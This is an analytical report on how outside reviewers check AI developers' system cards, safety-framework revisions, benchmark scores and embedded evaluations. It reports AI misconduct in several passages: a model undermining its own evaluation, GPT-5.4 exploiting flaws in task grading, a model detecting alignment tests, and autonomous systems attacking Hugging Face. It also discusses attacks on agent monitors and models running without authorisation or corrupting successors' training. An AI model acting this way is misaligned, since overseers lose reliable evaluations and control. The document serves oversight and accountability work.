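Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company defended it by citing national security and its terms, which forbid customers to build competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that Fable 5 had been passing these requests to a less capable model, though Anthropic had written in the original card that it would not. People who learn about a card from the news depend on how the reporter read it as well as on the developer's honesty.

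This case supports the idea that a few readers can protect everyone else. Very few users would have opened the card, and those who got a worse answer could not have told it apart from an ordinary mistake. Because several people read it, all users got a more honest product within days.

But the passage was unusually easy to catch. It was in the introduction, around page 13, although both Fortune reporters described it as buried. Anthropic also stated plainly that users would not see the safeguard, so a reader didn't need to compare tables or question a method. The people most likely to open a system card on the day of its release are AI developers, and they were the people the policy affected. In Schwartz and Wilde's terms, they were informed customers defending their own interests. A weak argument about biological weapons on page 30 harms no reader in particular, and it is far less likely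 to cause an uproar the same day.

### Promises that change between versions

To check whether a developer kept its promises, a reader has to know what they were. Developers set out their promises in safety frameworks, which they revise. A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common these are.

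Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Only seven developers had more than one labelled version. From these he compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, classifying each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added in the new version. He counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a given result.

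He then classified each change by what a reader would learn from the developer's announcement or list of changes alone. He counted it as announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if the developer mentioned the general subject but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent otherwise.

Four of the 12 pairs came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no account of its revisions at all. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. Zhu calculated two rates:

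strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64 percent

lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30 percent

The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 69 percent. The interval for the lenient rate, which does not count them as silent, is 26 to 35 percent.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
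| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of the changes seem small but make it harder to hold a developer to its commitments. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once described a model "substantially accelerating" progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version compared progress only with "historical rates", although Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its definitions. A critic could have tested a claim against the old wording with a calculation, but the new wording is much more open to argument.

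In the first version, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The second version reduced this to a clause that let OpenAI decide whether to use third-party evaluators, and its 12-item list of changes did not include this one.

Developers were also more likely to be silent about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. In the eight pairs with an account, 70 percent of weakenings were silent under the strict standard, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings, which include commitments that a developer removed or moved to another document, made up 75 percent of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs.

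The gap between 70 and 52 percent rests on only 54 strengthenings, and changes within one revision aren't independent, since the same people wrote the announcement. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs, which is more reassuring. If each pair were a coin toss, seven or more would go that way about 3.5 percent of the time. Zhu doesn't infer that companies were hiding anything. The people who write the announcements may just be prouder of what they have added.

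A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, solves most of the problem. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions. Zhu traced one of these in full and found that it marked all five material changes, while the accompanying list of changes omitted two. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening some commitments, but didn't mention dropping a promise to maintain a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

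The study has serious limits. Zhu designed the coding rules, was testing his own hypothesis and settled the disputed cases alone. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding, and no second person coded any of the changes independently. On whether a change had been announced, further runs of the same model produced different results from Zhu's in many cases. After re-examining those cases, he moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on the three-way choice was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

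Nearly all of that disagreement was about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The models and Zhu agreed 94 percent of the time on whether the developer had mentioned a change at all, so the lenient figure of 30 percent is more reliable than the strict figure of 64 percent. But every coder other than Zhu was a version of Claude, and models from one family may well make the same mistakes. The results also depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

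Anyone with both versions of a document can find unannounced changes, but only by comparing the two, as Zhu did. Before Zhu, few people seem to have attempted this on such a scale. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Readers can't always compare versions, however. Anthropic lists the changes between four versions of its separate compliance framework but has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can now check the list against the texts.

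### Will the cards get worse?

Some people who follow AI safety expect system cards to get worse, and argue that outsiders should make scrutinizing them a priority. Their main worry is that developers will have more to gain from misleading cards as models become more dangerous. An honest card would then be more likely to alarm governments, the public and the developer's own staff, any of whom might try to slow the company down just when falling behind would hurt it most.

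Checking could become harder at the same time. Developers may release models so quickly that critics have little time with each card, and may rely more on private information that they say they must protect. They will also let AI models write more of the text. The quality may suffer most when the models write just well enough for a tired employee to accept their work, since nobody will use very bad models for this and very good ones would cause no problem.

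There are reasons to be more hopeful. AI models can run more experiments and read more transcripts than human staff could. As the stakes rise, developers may put more effort into system cards, and more people may want to check them. Judging by page counts, Anthropic, at least, does not seem to be cutting back yet, though length is a poor measure of quality.

The proposed remedy is mostly ordinary criticism done more systematically. Reviewers would check whether each conclusion follows from the evidence and look for other explanations of a result, such as a model behaving well because it recognised that it was being tested. They would ask the people who designed a test what they think of the developer's results. Someone would keep a running list of improvements and share it with staff at the companies.

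All the criticism described so far will teach developers to publish less if a flawed card brings more bad press than no card. Detailed cards give critics something to criticise. In 2025 Stein-Perlman could criticise OpenAI's four biology tests in detail because OpenAI had reported them. Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cybersecurity risks but did not share the results, so there was nothing to analyse.

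The Fable 5 case shows how this could happen. Anthropic got into trouble over a safeguard that it had described voluntarily and that outsiders might never have detected. It responded by changing the safeguard, but another company could leave such a paragraph out next time. Larkfield, the invented developer, would face the same choice if critics attacked it for the four words about a filter on page 140, and deleting those words would be the easiest way to avoid a repeat.

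The suggested solution is that a reviewer who finds a mistake one company has admitted should also name the rivals that have not said whether they made the same mistake, and ask them. This is fairer and adds only a few sentences, but it makes the headline duller, and reporters have little reason to include the comparison.

### What it costs to be a watchdog

Because so few people regularly read system cards, losing even one reader matters. Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and the work of one person. AI Lab Watch listed safety measures AI companies should take and graded the companies on what they were doing. The site on dangerous-capability tests followed in 2025, with plans to cover safeguards too.

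Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he had stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. The newsletter ended the same month after 20 issues, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*. He gave no reason in the notice, and he was entitled to move on after a year and a half. But the project had no institution behind it to appoint a successor, as a brokerage can when an analyst leaves, and fewer people could replace him than could replace a departing Linux specialist.

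Watchdogs can also face legal pressure. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, legal demands for documents, on several of its critics. One was Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53 and opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the full list of demands, which included Encode's sources of funding and all its documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his working life.

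OpenAI gave a different account. Elon Musk was suing the company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or a competitor was funding its critics. He said such subpoenas are routine and that lawyers commonly begin with broad requests and then negotiate. In his first public account of the subpoena, Calvin had already said that Musk had no connection with Encode. He had also said that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about Musk and Encode's funders. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and according to Calvin, OpenAI never responded to the objection.

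The Midas Project received a similar subpoena, although its founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had taken no part in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI asked for the group's funding sources and its documents about OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston took the request for documents to include every conversation about the restructuring with a journalist or former employee. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly about the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

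Both groups were campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring, and criticism of a system card was not what prompted the subpoenas. Nobody has shown that Mowshowitz or Greenblatt has received anything similar. Both groups also survived, and the Midas Project went on to accuse a developer of breaking SB 53. But the episode made being a critic riskier, which raises the cost c in Diekmann's game, and volunteers who hear about it may decide to leave the job to someone with a legal department. Weeks later, Futurism reported, Johnston revealed that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage about the subpoena.

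## Can outsiders reproduce the results developers publish?

Stein-Perlman and Greenblatt mostly checked whether a developer's conclusions followed from its evidence. This requires only the published documents, but it means trusting the reported scores. If OpenAI had marked its biology tests wrongly, careful reading would not have revealed the mistake.

An outsider can rerun a developer's test, which can confirm the score but nothing more. She needs the questions, the marking rules, the same version of the model, its settings and a similar computing budget. If the model works through tasks in many steps, she also needs the harness (or scaffold), which is the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again after a mistake.

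Alternatively, she can test the claim with tasks of her own. This requires access to the model, knowledge of the subject and time, but not the developer's questions. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute could run automated tests within days, but its most thorough tests, with human experts, could take several weeks. The developer can also object, as Larkfield did about Tern, that she measured something different.

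### The missing settings

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to rerun their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, usually the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For tests of agents, the researchers also looked for the plan and the limits of the test, and never found either.

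Independent testers' entries were not much more complete. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the collection did not capture. Only 1.8 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so nearly all of them had no second score to compare.

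Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety found similar problems when it compared the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on the company's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, some on a large computing budget, and some on configurations that customers cannot get. A rich university could solve the budget problem, but not the others. For a time outsiders couldn't rerun any of the tests, because Anthropic shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive.

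Simula also criticised how Anthropic presented bad news. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to evaluate it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at blocking prompt injections, which are malicious instructions meant to change what a user's request does. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but under a reassuring headline. Simula considered this the clearest case of Anthropic making the model look better than the evidence justified, and noted that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines.

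Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its model compared with competitors' models. Contamination happens when a model's training data includes test questions, so the model may reproduce memorized answers. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. Simula assessed the documents and did not test the models, so its analysis shows which results outsiders can't check, but not whether any are wrong.

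### When independent scores disagree

Sometimes an outsider does manage to run the same benchmark and gets a very different score.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Independent score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% | Unknown |
| o3 on FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% | More computing power, perhaps a different version |
| GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 68% | Different harness |
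| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.99% | 63% or 99.9% | Different harness |

The first three independent scores come from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself. It ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 16 times on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI suspected that different settings caused the ten-point gap but couldn't say which ones, because testers often do not report their prompts or temperature.

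The o3 case attracted more attention. When OpenAI presented the model in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said it could solve over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had managed more than 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and two days later Epoch AI published a much lower score for the model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Chen had specified "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model had a lot of computing power for each problem. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, the 25 percent was probably an upper limit, from a version with more computing power than the one customers got.

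The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes a series of reasoning tests, also found that the released o3 did much worse than the December preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* mentions changes in the model's architecture and training data as possible reasons. If so, the score OpenAI announced belonged to a different model from the one it sold, and outsiders could not have reproduced that score by testing the released version.

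Epoch AI could check the claim because it had created FrontierMath, most of which isn't public. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. Those 50 can help show whether a model had learned the other answers, because it would probably do worse on them if it had.

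Similar disagreements continued in 2026. Early that year, Epoch AI reran SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. GPT-5.1 scored eight points below OpenAI's figure, while GPT-5.2 scored 74 percent, closer to OpenAI's figure. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the gap to the harness.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored nearly 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 63 percent with another. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation measured both scores, the higher with a particularly powerful harness and the lower with its standard one. Both scores are true, and a customer who builds a good harness may get something like the higher one, but she can't tell from OpenAI's 99.99 percent alone how much work that will take.

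Forlini also compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test was 4.2 percent in the first copy, 2 percent a few hours later, and 4.2 percent again the next day. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had its score on a cybersecurity test changed from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. OpenAI said it might reverse that change because the higher score used a reasoning level that customers can't buy. It also said that scores normally vary by a few points and that it made the changes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance.

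Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions. That number matters. For a rate p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 4.2 percent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on a test of 100 questions and 0.2 points on a test of 10,000. A drop from 4.2 to 2 percent could therefore easily be chance on the smaller test, but on the larger one it would suggest that OpenAI had changed something important.

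The best evidence that developers report scores honestly also comes from Epoch AI. It ran GPQA Diamond on the best models of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and compared its results with scores the developers had reported or endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant. The developers' scores were about 0.7 points higher on average, and two of the eight were lower than Epoch AI's. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of 4 points, but large exaggerations seem to be rare on this benchmark.

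GPQA Diamond, however, needs no elaborate harness, which probably makes it easier to reproduce than SWE-bench Verified or ARC-AGI-3. In the broader collection behind *Evaluation Cards*, several organisations had reported 181 of the same results, and 94 of these differed between organisations by more than 5 percent. Some of those differences are surely due to chance, since the researchers used the same cutoff for every test, whatever its size.

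An independent score isn't always more accurate than the developer's. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's tests of GLM-4.6, a model that many companies host for customers. The model scored around 80 percent on GPQA Diamond through some hosts but below 40 percent through others, because of faults such as empty or truncated answers. An outsider who tested the model only through a faulty host might have accused the developer of doubling its score.

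### One benchmark, many tests

Even scores from the same developer may not be comparable over time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, traces how developers ran SWE-bench Verified. Its author also wrote OpenAI's explanation of why the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured programming ability.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged the results of 25 attempts, then went back to five attempts for Mythos and Opus 4.7, with reasoning set to maximum. OpenAI was more consistent but used only 477 tasks. Google averaged the results of ten attempts for Gemini 3.

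Leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks can change a model's score by more than the improvements companies have announced for some new models. Suppose a model solves 375 of the 500, or 75 percent. Its score on the remaining 477 would be 78.6 percent if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 73.8 percent if it had solved them all.

A test's computing budget can greatly affect its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills in which a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so an attacker who could afford more computing power might achieve more than the institute measured.

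The changes to SWE-bench Verified may not be deliberate. The LessWrong post describes the weeks before a launch as chaotic. A team might plan ten runs, lose three to technical faults, and report five because everyone else is ready to release the model. Readers can allow for such a change if they are told about it, but many results omit even the number of attempts.

### Faults in the tests themselves

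A rerun with identical settings will also reproduce any mistakes in the questions. *Why the Leaderboard Lies* reports that Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after its own audit found errors in 42 percent of the problems. Developers had been citing the benchmark for well over a year. Epoch AI's decision to check for errors and publish the result is encouraging, but users of the old scores could not have guessed that so many questions were faulty.

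Benchmarks for agents can fail in more ways. OpenAI lists missing files, unreliable tools, and grading that requires details the task never mentioned, all of which make a model look worse than it is. Other faults inflate a model's score. For example, the project's history can contain the correct fix, which the model can copy instead of working it out.

A score alone won't show that a model exploited a flaw in the test, but a transcript of the model's steps may. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the marking. When those successes were excluded, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An outsider who had repeated the test and trusted the automatic marking would have confirmed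 a figure about twice METR's corrected estimate.

Transcripts can also weaken a reassuring result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might stop its release, and the model answered correctly. But in 52 percent of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for such problems every time they run a test. Nobody seems to have counted how often outsiders read published transcripts, but few people read software licences or company filings, so there is little reason to expect many readers. Reading thousands of transcripts is tedious. AI models can now do much of it, though they may miss tricks they would use themselves.

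### When the developer's safeguards block the test

In April 2026, Anthropic described serious flaws that Claude Mythos had found in widely used software. Outsiders could study the fixes to confirm that the flaws existed, but they could not check how much help the model had needed because Anthropic did not disclose its full method.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three other models the files that contained six of these flaws. Each model had three attempts per flaw. They found the right flaw in only six of 54 attempts, with Claude Opus 4.7 finding one and Kimi K2 none. The models often settled too early on another plausible problem in the file. This could mean that Mythos was far better than the other models, or that Anthropic's method was far better than the researchers'. David and Gervais say their results do not refute Anthropic's claims.

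Outsiders could use Fable 5 but could not make it answer every question, because its safeguards blocked many prompts and passed them to Opus 4.8 if the tester allowed it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the independent testing company Vals AI therefore calculated two scores. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 came second with 93.18 percent when Opus answered the blocked questions, and 94th with 55.56 percent when the blocked questions counted as failures. Scientists might care most about the lower score, but it is a bad guide to what the model could do if somebody got around the safeguards.

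Reporting accuracy only on the questions a model answered creates a different problem, because the model gets an easier test if its safeguards block the harder questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 was more accurate than GPT-5 when it answered, but GPT-5 had higher raw scores on several benchmarks, which the paper attributes to GPT-5 attempting more questions. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific work, provides some evidence against the idea that refusals leave Fable 5 with an easier test. Fable 5 answered only 108 of 181 tasks at two levels of the test, but its refusals did not simply follow difficulty, and all eight comparison models got perfect scores on four of the tasks it refused.

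Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards at any time, so the same test may give a different score a month later. Mythos 5 was not publicly available for independent tests.

### What only the developer can report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mapped which subjects outsiders cover by examining 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most by third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly.

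Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and third parties' reports averaged 2.64. The comparison favors third parties because the researchers searched for papers and leaderboards on these subjects but counted developers' reports even if they didn't cover them. The researchers also did not judge the quality of the evaluations. Still, outsiders clearly can test a model for bias, harmful content or unequal performance, since they only have to use it and examine its answers.

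Outsiders can't independently find out what it cost to train a model, where the data came from or how much the people who labelled it earned. Only about 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned labour, and third parties hardly covered it either. Environmental reporting declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had shown that they could do it. Meta, for instance, gave detailed figures for several early models. More outside researchers would not fill these gaps unless developers gave them the underlying figures.

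Outsiders also concentrate on famous models, mainly American and then Chinese ones. This helps people who use frontier developers' models but leaves smaller models with little scrutiny. The study excluded tests for severe dangers such as biological weapons, so it can't show how well outsiders cover those. Such tests often require a model without its usual safeguards, which few outsiders can get.

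### Reasons for secrecy, and audit cards

Developers have several reasons to withhold what outsiders need. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are expensive to produce and dangerous if leaked. Competitors could copy details of the design and training, and criminals could use details of the safeguards to defeat them. Training data may contain private information.

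Other reasons are harder to defend. A developer may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims. It may also prefer not to identify the exact version of a model so that it can send evaluators one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders compare versions without learning how they work.

One developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that companies no longer reported environmental costs because the subject had become touchy and they did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

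Evaluators keep secrets too, because a developer that sees their questions may train on them, deliberately or not, and the test then loses its value. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts for 30 days. But secrecy also means that fewer people can find errors in a test.

An audit card could make some of these problems visible without revealing the secrets. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes the card as a standard record of how an evaluation was done. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The evaluators should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

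Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and third parties, and scored each item from 0 to 2. The reports did fairly well at describing what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection, payment and conflicts of interest. None specified what would make its findings out of date. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two called for reports to disclose access and resources.

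Audit cards take time to fill in, which is a burden for a small evaluator with a deadline, and they don't include the questions or harness needed for a rerun. They also depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. On an audit card for Tern, Larkfield would have to state whether it had tested the model with its safeguards on, so readers would no longer have to find the mention of the filter on page 140. But if Larkfield gave a false answer, a reader would still need access to Tern or to the test logs to find out.

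## How many evaluators work inside the developers, and how independent are they?

Much of what outsiders can't check from public material is in a developer's logs and unreleased models, or is known only to its staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show some of it to a few outside organisations. This could help a lot, since one evaluator with internal access added more in the earlier calculation than any number of public readers could. But that result depended on her being free to look where she liked and report what she found, and real evaluators work under agreements that limit both.

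### A small field with few funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68 percent were internal. About 166 were run by outside organisations, a little over two per card.

The same outside organisations appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small group of charities, companies and governments provided much of the funding, which was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The paper could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true network may differ. It also counts a quick benchmark the same as a two-month investigation.

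The same evaluators keep appearing, which is partly an advantage. An organisation that has tested several developers' models can tell when one developer falls behind the others, but it will also bring the same blind spots to all of them.

Money is less scarce than it used to be. According to METR's *Updates*, the nonprofit raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million from the government. By contrast, OpenSSL's developers were getting about $2,000 a year in donations when Heartbleed appeared.

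The team on any one job is still small. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, spent mostly on the single question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

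Even so, a very small team can find a lot once it has inside access. In March, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result from OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on the exercise. These results are some of the best evidence that a few verifiers can be enough, at least when the question is narrow and the developer cooperates.

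Evaluators rarely work without developers' cooperation. METR lists 15 public reports on the abilities of particular models since 2023 and marks 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator that lost the cooperation of both OpenAI and Anthropic would have few frontier models left to test before release.

Developers also have a practical reason to admit only a few outsiders, because every evaluator with access is another possible leak. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

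### Why testing the final version came to seem inadequate

Outside testing used to happen mostly in the last weeks before a release. OpenAI has supported tests of early versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside organisations tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack computers. But evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the developer was about to release.

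Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint is too late. Its main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of that checkpoint could not have caught it.

Apollo expects more cases like this, partly because developers use their models internally, often long before the public can, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that period. It could, for instance, run without authorisation inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor.

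The danger also depends on the safeguards around the model. Two companies could have identical models, but one might monitor all its AI agents while the other monitored only half. Testing the model would not reveal this difference, so an evaluator would have to examine the monitoring system and find out how staff respond to its warnings.

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good test result is weak evidence of how they behave in real use. Evaluators also need evidence such as the model's reasoning, training records and transcripts of real tasks, most of which developers keep inside the company.

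Apollo is an interested party, since it described its own steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator in the same post. But METR had published a similar argument in January 2025, well before it was offered a place to work inside Anthropic, and the Hugging Face attack is hard to dismiss. The argument is weaker for misuse. If criminals use Tern for cyberattacks, the risk depends on the version that Larkfield sells and the safeguards that come with it, and an outside customer can test those.

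In early 2026, METR used an arrangement between a pre-release test and an embedded team. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR assessed the companies rather than individual models, and intended to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models were released.

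### What a reviewer sees and what readers get

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, a draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 was below one of the company's thresholds.

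METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up on the answers in writing and in calls with staff, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and how much training might have affected the model's visible reasoning. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

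Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between the two organizations. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. This review helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

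The published review omits some of the problems the reviewers found. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Fixing mistakes before publication is good, but readers who count the criticisms in the final version will underestimate how much the review was needed. METR mentions the earlier numbers only in a footnote.

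Later reviews followed much the same pattern. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says the evidence for the February 2026 report included five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic supplied a private version of the August report and extensive other data.

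The private version of a report can differ from the public one in tone as well as detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence wasn't false, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two. Even a careful reader of the public version couldn't have corrected that impression, and METR could do so only because it had both versions.

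METR's longest stay at Anthropic produced the most heavily redacted report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

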